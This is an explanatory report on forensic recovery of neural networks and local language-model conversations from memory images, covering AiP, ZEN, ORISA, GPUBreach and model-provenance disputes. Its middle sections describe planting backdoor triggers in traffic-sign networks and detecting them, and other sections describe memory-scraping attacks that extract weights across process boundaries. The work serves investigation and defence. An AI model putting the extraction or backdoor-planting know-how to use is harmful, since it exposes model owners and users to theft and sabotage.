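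The recovered objects still contain addresses from the old process. AiP builds an empty network with the same layers and copies only the weights into it, instead of repairing every address.

AiP makes the copy using NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, because both frameworks can turn NumPy arrays into their own tensors. For the first layer, AiP creates an empty 3×3×3×32 array, checks that it has recovered the expected 864 numbers and fills the array with them. The framework converts the array into a tensor, which AiP attaches to the first layer of the empty network. The new tensor can be in main memory or on a GPU, regardless of where the original was. In the experiments, the networks came from a Linux machine and ran again on a Windows machine with a different GPU.

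AiP can also help determine the input format the network expects. The framework stores each prepared input as a tensor, so AiP looks for tensors with the shape that the first layer accepts. An image recovered this way shows the order of the color channels and the range to which the program scaled their values. It does not show how the program converted the original camera picture into that tensor, but an investigator testing only the network does not need that information.

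### Why TensorFlow took longer than PyTorch

PyTorch links its Python objects to the lower-level tensors more tightly than TensorFlow does. Once AiP had found the root object of a PyTorch network, it could follow addresses to the weights without searching the heap again.

Oygenblik and colleagues measure the difference by density:

density = data structures needed for rehosting / all data structures found.

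The density was 1.0 for every PyTorch network, so AiP had nothing to discard from them. For TensorFlow the average was 0.56. AiP also counted the invalid tensors that had a plausible shape and number of elements but a broken address or a reference count of zero. It found none for PyTorch and between 8 and 849 per network for TensorFlow.

The effect on recovery time is clearest for VGG16, since both versions of this network had 16,456,108 weights:

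| Network | Framework | Weights | Invalid tensors | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | TensorFlow 2.3 | 16.5 million | 36 | 14,884 seconds |
| VGG16 | TensorFlow 2.4 | 16.5 million | 33 | 1,046 seconds |
| VGG16 | PyTorch 1.10 | 16.5 million | 0 | 94.8 seconds |
| VGG16 | PyTorch 1.11 | 16.5 million | 0 | 102.5 seconds |
| ResNet152 | TensorFlow 2.4 | 94.6 million | 849 | 18,875 seconds |
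| ResNet152 | PyTorch 1.11 | 60.3 million | 0 | 648 seconds |

PyTorch's speed advantage depends heavily on the version of TensorFlow. Oygenblik and colleagues highlight that PyTorch 1.10 was about 157 times faster than TensorFlow 2.3, but it was only about ten times faster than TensorFlow 2.4, which took 1,046 seconds for the same network.

The number of weights does not explain the times. With TensorFlow 2.3, a text network with 2.8 million weights took 9,781 seconds, and ResNet152, with 94.6 million, took 9,551. Oygenblik and colleagues conclude that the method scales well to larger networks. The time plausibly depends more on the objects AiP searches than on the size of the buffers they lead to. But AiP recovered more Python objects for VGG16 with TensorFlow 2.4 than with 2.3, and still finished 14 times faster. Without an explanation for that difference, these results are a poor basis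 for predicting the time for a much larger network.

### Thirty models recovered

Oygenblik and colleagues tested five kinds of network in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch. ResNet152 and MobileNetV1 classified traffic signs, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a type of network that processes text in sequence, judged whether movie reviews were positive. AiP recovered and rehosted all 30 models. Each had the same accuracy as before:

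| Network | Weights, TensorFlow | Weights, PyTorch | Accuracy before and after, TensorFlow | Accuracy before and after, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94,583,573 | 60,344,387 | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 21,378,133 | 3,232,991 | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 6,487,724 | 6,487,776 | 82.6% | 64.1% |
| VGG16 | 16,456,108 | 16,456,108 | 72.1% | 66.5% |
| LSTM | 2,757,761 | 920,385 | 84.2% | 79.5% |

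For each network and framework, the weight count and accuracy were identical in all three versions of the framework, so the 30 models probably contained only ten distinct sets of trained weights. Repeating a network across versions is a reasonable test of whether AiP copes with changes in the framework, but it adds little evidence about other kinds of network.

The table also shows that networks with the same name sometimes differed between frameworks. ResNet152 had 57% more weights in TensorFlow than in PyTorch, and MobileNetV1 had more than six times as many. The TensorFlow version of MobileNetV1 included SSD, a method for locating objects in an image, which may account for much of the difference. The TensorFlow LSTM was bidirectional, so it also processed the text backwards. VGG16 is therefore the best basis for comparing the frameworks.

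Equal accuracy is good evidence that AiP put the tensors in the right places. If it had swapped two layers or read a tensor in the wrong order, the accuracy would almost certainly have fallen. But equal accuracy does not show that AiP recovered every weight exactly, because networks with a few flipped bits stayed almost as accurate as the originals in the DeepFreeze experiment.

Oygenblik and colleagues had the original networks, so they could have compared the weights byte by byte to check that the recovered ones were identical, but they report only how many weights AiP recovered and how accurate the networks were. They also write that the rehosted network must give the same answer as the original for every input. The published figures are consistent with that but do not confirm it.

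Outsiders can repeat only part of the evaluation. In the code's appendix, Oygenblik and colleagues say they could not release the original memory images because of their size and restrictions on the test systems. They instead provide images of two PyTorch networks, YOLOv8 and MobileNetV2, but none from TensorFlow, where AiP had to reject wrong candidates. Researchers can make new TensorFlow images, although the team estimates that an experiment of this kind takes six days of work and two terabytes of storage.

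### Snapshots of a network in training

An investigator may have to examine a network whose weights are still changing. To test this case, Oygenblik and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 and ResNet152 continuously and took ten snapshots of each, five minutes apart. The weight and layer counts match the TensorFlow versions, so the test also covered the more difficult framework.

From the fifth snapshot to the eighth, 10% of the training images contained a backdoor trigger. The share of triggered images that fooled the network rose from almost zero to about 98% for MobileNetV2 and 100% for ResNet152. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 95.1% and 95.8% for MobileNetV2 and between 97.5% and 98.0% for ResNet152, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the attack. The backdoor survived when training returned to clean images for the last two snapshots.

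AiP recovered the networks from all 20 snapshots, and both their accuracy and the backdoor's success rate matched those measured on the running networks. The backdoor result makes this stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because it shows that the recovered networks also kept the hidden behavior. But Oygenblik and colleagues took each snapshot at the end of a training interval, and they do not report whether the weights were changing during capture. The two images would be most likely to disagree if they were.

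### Looking for a backdoor

Oygenblik and colleagues also compared black-box and white-box testing in a simulated crash investigation. They trained 32 traffic-sign networks in TensorFlow 2.3 and planted backdoors in 24 of them, using four kinds of trigger that made the networks misclassify other signs as speed limit signs. One investigator used AEVA, a black-box test, on the deployed networks. The other recovered the networks with AiP and applied Neural Cleanse, a white-box test. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change to an image that would push the network toward a given answer, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor.

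| | AEVA, black-box | Neural Cleanse, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored networks detected | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| False alarms in the 8 clean networks | 0 | 0 |
| Average time for ResNet152 | about 57 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| Average time for MobileNetV1 | about 43 hours | about 1.5 hours |

(The text of the paper mentions 32 correctly identified backdoors, but its results table contains only 24 poisoned networks.)

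Neural Cleanse also flagged a non-target category in four of the backdoored networks. An investigator could recognize these false alarms because the change needed for the real target was much smaller. Even with the recovery times for TensorFlow 2.3 included, the white-box approach was about 14 times faster for ResNet152 and 21 times faster for MobileNetV1.

The comparison shows that having the weights helps, but it uses only one test of each kind, and a better black-box test might have found some of the backdoors. Some of the backdoors also barely worked. In one network, the trigger succeeded on just 1.3% of images, and it is unclear what Neural Cleanse detected there.

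The recovered network could provide more than statistical evidence in court. Neural Cleanse produces an image of the suspected trigger, which investigators could compare with signs near the crash site. They could also feed photographs of those signs to the rehosted network and show how it responds.

### Newer frameworks, obfuscation and trusted hardware

The tested framework versions are now old. PyTorch 1.11 dates from March 2022 and TensorFlow 2.4 from December 2020. To find a network's objects, AiP needs a component written for the network's framework, with definitions of that framework's data structures. *The Sherlock Holmes of AI*, a Georgia Tech news article from October 2024, states that AiP needs no specific knowledge of a model's framework, platform or version, but this is true only of the general method.

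Oygenblik and colleagues argue that extending AiP takes little work. Supporting another version of TensorFlow or PyTorch required three to five new definitions. For a new framework, an analyst would have to describe the objects that connect its layers to their tensors. TensorFlow and PyTorch each had fewer than ten kinds of these objects. AiP handled three versions of each framework, which supports the estimate for new versions, but the researchers did not test it on a third framework. *Memory Forensics on ML Processes*, an undated tutorial, describes building a separate tool for PyTorch 2.0.0.

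Oygenblik and colleagues argue that developers who only use a framework can rename their models and layers, but the framework still needs the shapes and addresses. Someone who controls the framework could rearrange its data structures, and an analyst would then have to work out the new arrangement, perhaps with existing tools. Redesigning the software that controls the GPU could defeat AiP, but they consider this too much work for most developers. They base these arguments on how frameworks work and did not test AiP on an obfuscated framework.

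Trusted hardware is a stronger defense because it can prevent an analyst from obtaining a readable image at all. Oygenblik and colleagues respond that every memory forensics tool has this limitation, and that AiP would work if someone obtained the protected memory. That is probably right, but what matters to a defender is that AiP cannot get past such protection itself.

The experiments did not test AiP on large models. The largest network had 94.6 million weights, about one eighty-fifth as many as Llama 3 8B, which is itself small for a language model by current standards. Metadata might not be the main obstacle at larger sizes, because large language models have relatively few, very large tensors. Llama 3 8B has 291 tensors, whereas AiP followed 940 GPU addresses for ResNet152. The experiments also did not cover quantized weights or models split into shards across devices. To recover a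 sharded model, an analyst would need a GPU memory image from every device.

### Recovering the code of customized models

AiP's 30 models were standard designs, so the investigator's framework already had code for their layers. Custom layers are harder to rehost because weights and shapes alone do not specify what a new kind of layer does. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool called ZEN, which also recovers the model's code.

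Python converts source code into bytecode, a series of simple instructions, before running it. The bytecode has to be in memory while the program runs, even if the source code is not. ZEN collects the bytecode, along with details such as function names and arguments, and selects the parts that belong to the layers of the network. For one drone's vision model with 9.3 million weights, this selection reduced 59,054 functions to 342.

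Even the right code may depend on other software that is missing from the investigator's machine. ZEN therefore looks for the public model that the unknown one was developed from, by comparing the weights' shapes, the layer structure and the code with a library of known models. It identified the drone's model as a version of YOLOv5, an open object detector. The investigator can then install the public model with all the software it needs, and ZEN adds the customized code. For the drone, ZEN added nine classes and eight functions and changed three others.

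The researchers tested ZEN on seven public models and 14 customized versions of them. It identified the correct public model for all 21 and got them all to run again. For 13 of the 14 customized models, the weights and structure alone were not enough to produce a working copy in ONNX, a common format for exchanging neural networks. This is good evidence that recovering the weights is often not enough to rebuild a working model. The perfect identification rate is less informative, because each customized model was based on a public model already in the library, which may not be true of the models an investigator encounters.

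The code was often the better clue to a model's origin. YOLOv8-SPD, for example, was more similar to YOLOv5 than to its actual parent, YOLOv8, in its weight shapes and structure, with scores of 0.58 and 0.46 out of 1. In its code, it scored 0.15 for YOLOv5 and 0.63 for YOLOv8. ZEN combines the two kinds of score, and the published results fit the formula

overall similarity ≈ ¼ × similarity of structure + ¾ × similarity of code.

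Investigators can therefore also use memory images to check whether a company has used open software in breach of its license. The researchers tested this with YOLOv10, a legitimate successor to YOLOv8, as a stand-in for a suspect product. The two models' structures were quite different, with a similarity of 0.34, but their code had a similarity of 0.92, and the overall score of 0.77 correctly linked YOLOv10 to YOLOv8.

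ZEN's largest model was Llama 3, with 8.0 billion weights. The researchers used the public weights for the Llama models and judged success by reading the output for 100 text samples to see whether it was reasonable. This is weaker evidence of exact recovery than they give for the vision models, whose accuracy was the same before and after recovery. For nanoGPT, a small language model, the prediction error changed by up to 0.02, which the researchers attribute to resuming its training. They describe taking only main-memory images in these experiments, although the test machine had a GPU, so the study does not show that the method can recover billions of weights from GPU memory.

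### When the device is lost

Neither AiP nor ZEN can help if nobody can recover the device. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) considers a drone that continues to learn in flight and then crashes in hostile territory. The ground station has a copy of the model from before takeoff, but the drone's radio link may be too slow to transmit every change. The paper gives a range of 0.25 to 5 megabits per second for such links. Sending 94.6 million 32-bit weights once would take more than three hours at the slowest speed and about ten minutes at the fastest.

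FIRA therefore sends back only the weights that contribute most to the model's decisions, together with flight data. The ground station uses them to update its own copy. In simulated crashes, updating 5% of the neuron groups was enough to detect that someone had poisoned the training. The updated copy is inexact because most of its weights still date from before the flight.

Saltaformaggio, whose laboratory at Georgia Tech developed AiP, ZEN and FIRA, also lists a 2026 paper on recovering conversations with language models from phone memory.

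## Quantized language models in llama.cpp memory: the ORISA system

ORISA, another tool from the Georgia Tech laboratory, recovers deleted conversations with language models on phones. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues presented it in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. ORISA takes the model's weights from a file in the phone's storage rather than from memory, and uses the memory image to identify which file the app was running.

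The apps in the study run their models with llama.cpp, an open-source engine for quantized language models on ordinary computers and phones. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard. The desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio also use llama.cpp.

### Model files mapped into memory

llama.cpp loads models from GGUF files. The format's specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, divides a file into three parts. The first begins with the letters "GGUF" and contains general metadata, such as the architecture. The second gives the name, shape, dtype and position of every tensor, and the third contains the tensors' data. Zeros fill the gaps between tensors so that each one starts at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, normally 32.

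This layout lets the operating system map the file into memory. The file's contents then appear at a range of the program's virtual addresses, and the system reads each page from storage when the program first needs it. llama.cpp can use the mapped weights without copying them. ZeroEntropy's *GGUF and the K-Quant Family* describes streaming weights from disk in this way as one of the format's main uses.

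Mapping should help an analyst, because the serialized model stays at consecutive virtual addresses, with its metadata in front, for as long as the app uses it. But a memory image may contain only part of the model, because pages the program has not used yet are still in storage, and the system can discard mapped pages when memory runs short, since it can read them from the file again. A small language model typically uses all its layers for every token, so nearly every weight will have been in memory at some point, though not necessarily when the analyst took the image.

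### Blocks of 32 weights

Q4_0 is one of the simplest quantized formats in GGUF. The llama.cpp source code in *ggml quants* defines a Q4_0 block as one 16-bit scale factor followed by 32 four-bit integers, one for each weight. A block therefore takes up

2 + (32 × 4) / 8 = 18 bytes,

or 4.5 bits per weight. A 4096×4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, which fill 524,288 blocks and take up 9,437,184 bytes. As 16-bit floats, the same weights would take up 33,554,432 bytes.

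The formula for turning an integer back into a weight is the one used for SafetyCore, with the zero point fixed at 8:

w = d × (q − 8),

where d is the block's scale factor and q is the stored integer, from 0 to 15. When llama.cpp quantizes a model, it chooses d so that the weight furthest from zero gets the integer 0, and rounds the other weights to the nearest step. If the furthest weight is −0.4, for example, d is 0.05. Weights of 0.08 and 0.12 then both become the integer 10, and both come back as 0.10.

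The block does not record which of the two was originally larger. A perfect memory image would therefore give an analyst the exact model the app was running, but not the higher-precision model it came from.

The bytes also mean little to someone who doesn't know the block format. Size doesn't always distinguish one quantized format from another. The first four columns of this table follow C-Kernel-Engine's guide to quantization:

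| Format | Weights per block | Bytes per block | Bits per weight | Bytes for a 4096×4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 32 | 18 | 4.5 | 9,437,184 |
| Q4_K | 256 | 144 | 4.5 | 9,437,184 |
| Q6_K | 256 | 210 | 6.5625 | 13,762,560 |
| Q8_0 | 32 | 34 | 8.5 | 17,825,792 |

One Q4_K block is the same length as eight Q4_0 blocks, but it begins with 16 bytes of scaling information, followed by 128 bytes of integers. Reading Q4_K data as Q4_0 would produce the right number of weights, but nearly all of them would have the wrong values. The scale factors probably create a pattern that repeats every 18 bytes in Q4_0 data and every 144 bytes in Q4_K data. Xu and colleagues did not need to look for this pattern because they had the file.

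An analyst may need more than the format's name to decode the weights, because the details of a format can change while its name stays the same. For this reason, the GGUF specification requires quantized models to include a quantization version. The code in *ggml quants* also has a build option that reduces the 256-weight blocks to 64 weights. A single file can use different formats for different tensors, so an analyst needs to know the format of each tensor.

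llama.cpp can also rearrange blocks for speed, much as PyTorch packed the 8-bit weights in the DeepSteal experiment. Firefox includes a copy of the engine, and its code on Searchfox defines a layout that combines eight blocks of 2-bit weights and puts their main scale factors together at the start. The eight blocks take up 672 bytes in either arrangement. An analyst who searched memory for the exact bytes of a model file would probably miss weights stored this way.

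### The key-value cache

The weights are not the only large body of tensor data in a language model's memory. For each token, every layer calculates a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. Later tokens use the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value to take information from it. llama.cpp keeps these lists in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache contains

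2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens

individual numbers. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in the ORISA study, has 16 layers with eight key-value heads of 64 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers per token. For 256 tokens, that makes 4,194,304. Xu and colleagues report recovering 4,194 thousand "tensors" from this model's cache, so they evidently counted individual numbers.

That cache took up 8.66 MB, compared with about 1 GB for the model's weights. But the cache grows with the conversation, and at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens it would take up about 4.3 GB in 16-bit floats.

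An analyst looking for weights could easily mistake the cache for them. The cache normally consists of ordinary floats, many of them small, so it might pass the range test from the DeepFreeze experiment, while the quantized weights would not look like floats. Comparing two images taken at different times would help tell them apart, because the weights stay the same while the cache changes with every token. In a single image, the best evidence is the cache's metadata. llama.cpp labels each entry with the token's position and the conversation it belongs to, and ORISA uses these labels.

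### How ORISA restores a conversation

Xu and colleagues consider a suspect who plans a crime using a language model on a phone and then deletes the conversation. They began with Iris, an app that stored no record of its chats. Over five turns, the cache in the app's memory grew from 7.71 MB to 19.48 MB. When they started a new chat, which deleted the old one, the app discarded the address of the old cache but did not erase its contents.

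ORISA needs an image of the app's memory taken while the app is running, and a copy of its storage. It first identifies the model, because the tokens and the cache can't be interpreted without the right one. llama.cpp's objects in memory record the architecture, the number of layers and attention heads, the length of the vectors that represent tokens, the context length used in training and the quantization layout. ORISA finds the GGUF files in storage and selects the one whose metadata matches all of these.

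This combination may not always be unique, although Xu and colleagues call it a unique fingerprint. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes a model's weights but none of these properties. If a phone contained both the original model and a fine-tuned version, quantized in the same way, both files would match. This matters because the suspect in the paper's example uses a jailbroken model, one that answers requests the original would refuse. Comparing a few weights in memory with those in each file could identify the right file, but the paper doesn't describe such a check.

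ORISA next recovers the tokens. If the app has discarded their address, ORISA searches for a block of integers that are all valid token numbers for the model and have positions attached. It converts them back into text with the tokenizer in the GGUF file. It then finds the cache by its size and structure, and checks the cache's entries against the tokens.

Finally, ORISA loads everything into a new llama.cpp session on another computer, where an investigator can continue the conversation. Unlike AI Psychiatry, which copied weights out of memory, ORISA copies only the conversation.

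The new session can include text that the original model could no longer use. A model can process only a limited number of recent tokens, called its context window. Older tokens drop out of the window, but some of their data stays in memory until the app overwrites it. ORISA gives the new session a larger window and moves the surviving data into it.

### Results from ten apps

The main test covered all 60 combinations of ten Android apps, three model architectures (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) and two context windows (256 and 512 tokens). For each combination, Xu and colleagues fed the model invented project notes until the conversation exceeded 1,024 tokens, deleted the chat in the app and then captured the app's memory.

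ORISA recovered all the tokens and cache data inside the context window in every configuration. It also recovered some of the data that had dropped out, but the paper gives two sets of averages:

| Data outside the context window | Share recovered, according to the main text | Share recovered, according to the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32.60% | 38.02% |
| Cache | 38.59% | 32.60% |

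The results table is probably right, because 38.59% appears there only as the cache average for one app, PocketPal. According to the table, ORISA recovered about 20% of the older tokens with the 256-token window and about 56% with the 512-token window.

For Iris with Llama 3.2 and the smaller window, ORISA recovered 138 older tokens but enough cache data for about 174. The method should accept a cache entry only if it matches a recovered token, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

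The perfect result inside the window is more convincing, although the 60 configurations are not 60 independent tests because all ten apps use llama.cpp and so keep tokens and caches in similar structures. Xu and colleagues also adapted ORISA to a different engine, mllm, using new descriptions of its data structures, and recovered a conversation from its demonstration app. They tested only one mllm configuration.

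The researchers tested the rehosted sessions by asking each model to list the project notes. The models correctly recalled 46 notes on average, while the original context windows still contained only 27. The paper's figure of 169.6% for recovered knowledge comes from this comparison. The 46 notes are about half of the 94 that the researchers had entered on average.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues gave 30 original sessions and their rehosted copies the same 15 questions each, with a context window large enough for the whole conversation. The originals and the copies had identical numbers of correct and incorrect answers for every app and model listed, which is good evidence that ORISA restored the sessions accurately. But both versions invented answers to 26 of the 150 questions about facts they had not been given. The recovered text is therefore better evidence of what a suspect wrote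 than the rehosted model's later answers. Xu and colleagues also warn that an investigator's questions can influence those answers.

### If there is no model file

The researchers always had the model file, so ORISA's results show little about recovering weights. Without the file, ORISA could still find the token IDs, but it would need the right tokenizer from another source to decode them, and it could not continue the conversation.

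The simplest solution would be to get another copy of the file. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, examined what Ollama, LM Studio and four other programs leave on a Windows computer's disk. They deleted five models in each of the five programs that download them. The download records for all five models survived in Ollama, LM Studio, Msty and Jan, but none survived in GPT4All. LM Studio's records include the file's web address and hash, so if the model is still online, an investigator can download it again and confirm that it is identical.

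The weights of a private model would have to be recovered from memory. Xu and colleagues did not attempt this, so the following is inferred from how llama.cpp works. If the app had mapped a GGUF file, the memory image might still contain the file's metadata and many of its weights. Deleting the file would not immediately destroy them, because Android and Linux keep a deleted file's data as long as a program is using it. If the metadata at the start of the file was missing from the image, the names, shapes, formats and addresses of the tensors might be recoverable from llama.cpp's own objects.

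An encrypted model could leave a more complete copy in memory than an unprotected one. The app would have to put a decrypted copy in ordinary memory. The operating system can discard a mapped model's pages and read them from the file again, but it would have to keep the decrypted pages in memory or move them to swap space, which holds data that doesn't fit in memory.

Existing forensic studies do not test these possibilities. Jeong and colleagues did not examine memory. Murtuza captured the memory of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp while they were running on Windows and Linux, and lists the weights, the prompt and the output among the contents of llama.cpp's memory, but does not report extracting any weights. The study's recovery rates cover only prompts and responses on disk. LM Studio had saved all ten test prompts and their responses, while llama.cpp in interactive mode had saved none,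 so Murtuza considers memory capture critical for llama.cpp.

Murtuza also notes that llama.cpp can divide the work between the processor and a GPU, in which case an analyst may need an image of the GPU's memory too.

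## Recognizing a known model in raw accelerator memory: the Xilinx and GPUBreach experiments

An analyst may be able to identify which model a machine was running, without reconstructing it, by comparing the contents of memory with profiles of known models and picking the closest match. ORISA identified model files this way, using the hyperparameters that llama.cpp keeps in main memory. Other researchers have tried it on accelerator memory, where they had only leftover data or raw weights to work with.

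Identifying a known model in a memory image takes far less information than reconstructing a working one. The identification can be wrong, though, because some model in the library will always be the closest match, even if the right one isn't there.

### Leftover data on Xilinx boards

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure for a particular task, such as running a neural network. In *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*, Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024) ran an image classifier, ResNet-50, on a Xilinx ZCU104 board. After the program finished, they used the board's debugging tools to read the memory it had occupied, which the operating system had not cleared.

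They identified the model by searching the copied bytes for readable text and finding the name "resnet50_pt", apparently as part of a file path. This is the same kind of evidence as the layer names that ModelXtractor looked for in phone apps, and a developer could remove it by renaming the files. It also identifies only the program, so a company's retrained version of ResNet-50 would look the same if it kept the name.

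Madabhushi and colleagues used the profile in the next step, to recover the program's input. They had built it by running the same classifier on an image filled with a known value, which showed them where the program kept its input. The board did not randomize the layout of physical memory, so the next image was in the same place. In the demonstration, that image was a Xilinx sample picture in which they had overwritten some pixels with another recognizable value.

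The researchers list weights among the data their method reveals, but their results include none, and they did not rebuild a network. They describe copying the program's heap, which spanned about 23 MB. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so they would not all have fit even at one byte each. An attacker would have gained little from them anyway, since the model came with Xilinx's own software. The same profiling might locate the weights of a private model with an identical layout, but the researchers did not try this.

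A companion paper, *Resurrection Attack* (Madabhushi, Mummidi and colleagues, 2024), tested a similar board with a hardware unit that keeps programs out of each other's memory. The unit blocked access while the first program was running but did not erase its data afterwards, so the next program could read it. The test programs wrote only marker values. The paper proposes matching leftover data against profiles of known programs but does not demonstrate this on a neural network.

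Erasing a program's memory when it ends would have prevented both results. The companion paper suggests that Xilinx may have left this step out because it takes time. AMD, which owns Xilinx, confirmed the ZCU104 problem in August 2023.

### The GPUBreach fingerprint

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) identified language models from their weights. They exploited memory faults to read another program's data on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. An appendix describes how they used this access on models with seven to eight billion weights, which filled about 16 GB.

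A known model's fingerprint consists of three statistics for each layer: the mean of the weights, their standard deviation, and the fraction that are exactly zero.

None of the three depends on the order or shape of the weights, but the analyst still has to know the dtype and where each layer begins and ends. Lin and colleagues learned the layer positions from test runs of the public models, so the method relies on the unknown model being laid out like a known one.

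They then compared fingerprints by weighted cosine similarity. For two fingerprints a and b, a common form of this measure is

similarity = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ wᵢaᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢbᵢ²)),

where wᵢ is the importance given to the i-th statistic. The result is 1 if the two fingerprints are proportional, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites.

The following example uses invented numbers for a two-layer model. Each number measures how far a statistic is above or below its average across many models.

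| Invented fingerprint | Layer 1: mean | Layer 1: standard deviation | Layer 1: zeros | Layer 2: mean | Layer 2: standard deviation | Layer 2: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown model | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Known model A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Known model B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the standard deviations count double, the unknown model's similarity to A is 19 / (√19 × √20), or 0.97. Its similarity to B is −5 / (√19 × √13), or −0.32. The analyst would conclude that the unknown model is A or a closely related model.

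### Results for four model families

Lin and colleagues made reference fingerprints from four base models and compared these with 11 models in GPU memory: the four base models and seven other versions of them. The three versions of Llama 2 had identical scores, as did the three of Llama 3.

| Model in memory | Llama 2 reference | Llama 3 reference | Mistral reference | Gemma reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
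| Llama 2, three versions | 0.99 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, three versions | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, three versions | 0.94 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Gemma, base | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, Instruct | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.97 |

The closest match was the right family for all 11 models. Copying the memory took about a minute and a half, and calculating and comparing the fingerprints took about 15 minutes.

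Lin and colleagues summarize the similarity within families as above 0.99, but Gemma Instruct reached only 0.97. Scores between families were mostly far lower, except that Mistral scored 0.94 against Llama 2. Mistral was still identified correctly because its own reference scored higher. If the library had not included Mistral, the closest match would have been Llama 2, with a score that looks convincing. The lowest correct score was only 0.03 above the highest incorrect one, and Lin and colleagues did not test any model outside the four families.

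Lin and colleagues probably subtracted an average before calculating the scores in the table, as in the invented example. Standard deviations and shares of zeros cannot be negative, so fingerprints made of the raw statistics would rarely give negative scores. The layer boundaries or the weighting may come from the reference model, because Llama 2 scored −0.05 against the Mistral reference while Mistral scored 0.94 against the Llama 2 reference. An ordinary cosine similarity would be the same in both directions.

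The fingerprint identifies a model's family but not its version, because fine-tuning barely changes the three statistics. Lin and colleagues copied the weights but did not produce a model that runs, and they leave recovering the model's function to future work.

### The Pangu dispute

Other researchers use similar statistics on model files to test whether one model derives from another. In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI used the standard deviation of weights to argue that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated the standard deviation of four attention matrices in every layer. For each type of matrix, they measured how strongly the two models' values correlated across layers.

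The average correlation was 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known origin. For example, the curves of Qwen1.5-MoE remained very similar to those of the smaller Qwen model it was made from, although its developers had changed the architecture considerably.

Huawei's laboratory replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

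A correlation of 0.927 is less conclusive than it sounds. Each curve has only 48 points, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-14B, and neighboring layers tend to be similar. Smooth curves often correlate by chance, and even models that aren't copies of each other usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. Pangu was a clear outlier, but twelve models are too few to establish how often an independent model would score as high.

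*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested HonestAGI's method and others on more than 110 pairs of models. HonestAGI's method gave high scores to pairs that shared a base model, but its scores for pairs of independently trained models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. A moderately high score is therefore hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues propose measuring each matrix by its singular values σᵢ, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions:

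t = √(Σ σᵢ²).

They report that this separates the groups better, but the measure is closely related to the old one. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the squares of its elements, so for N weights with mean μ and standard deviation s, t is √(N × (s² + μ²)). The mean is usually close to zero and N is normally the same in every layer, so t is nearly proportional to the standard deviation across layers. The improvement may come mainly from the choice of matrices, since Chen and colleagues also include three from each layer's feed-forward network.

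### The Solar dispute

A second accusation came in January 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the head of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed a rival, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values inside each layer. Upstage presented its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologized the day after.

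Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the error. LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive, so almost any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the invented sets (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each set's average from its values changes the similarity to −1.

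Sionic AI repeated its comparison with the averages removed:

| Pair of models | Raw cosine similarity | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM, developed independently | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM, from which it derives | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unrelated Phi model had a higher raw similarity to GLM than Solar did. The corrected figures remove the evidence for copying, although Sionic AI notes that LayerNorm weights alone cannot show where a model came from. Digital Today quotes Upstage's chief executive as saying that these weights make up about 0.0004% of the model.

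### More reliable comparisons

Both disputes depended on what score to expect from unrelated models. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present a tool that reports this baseline with every score. They consider a false accusation the worst possible error, so the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. It reports a match as "statistically consistent" with derivation, not as proof of it.

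The tool identified the parent of all 13 derived models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. Even if those comparisons were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

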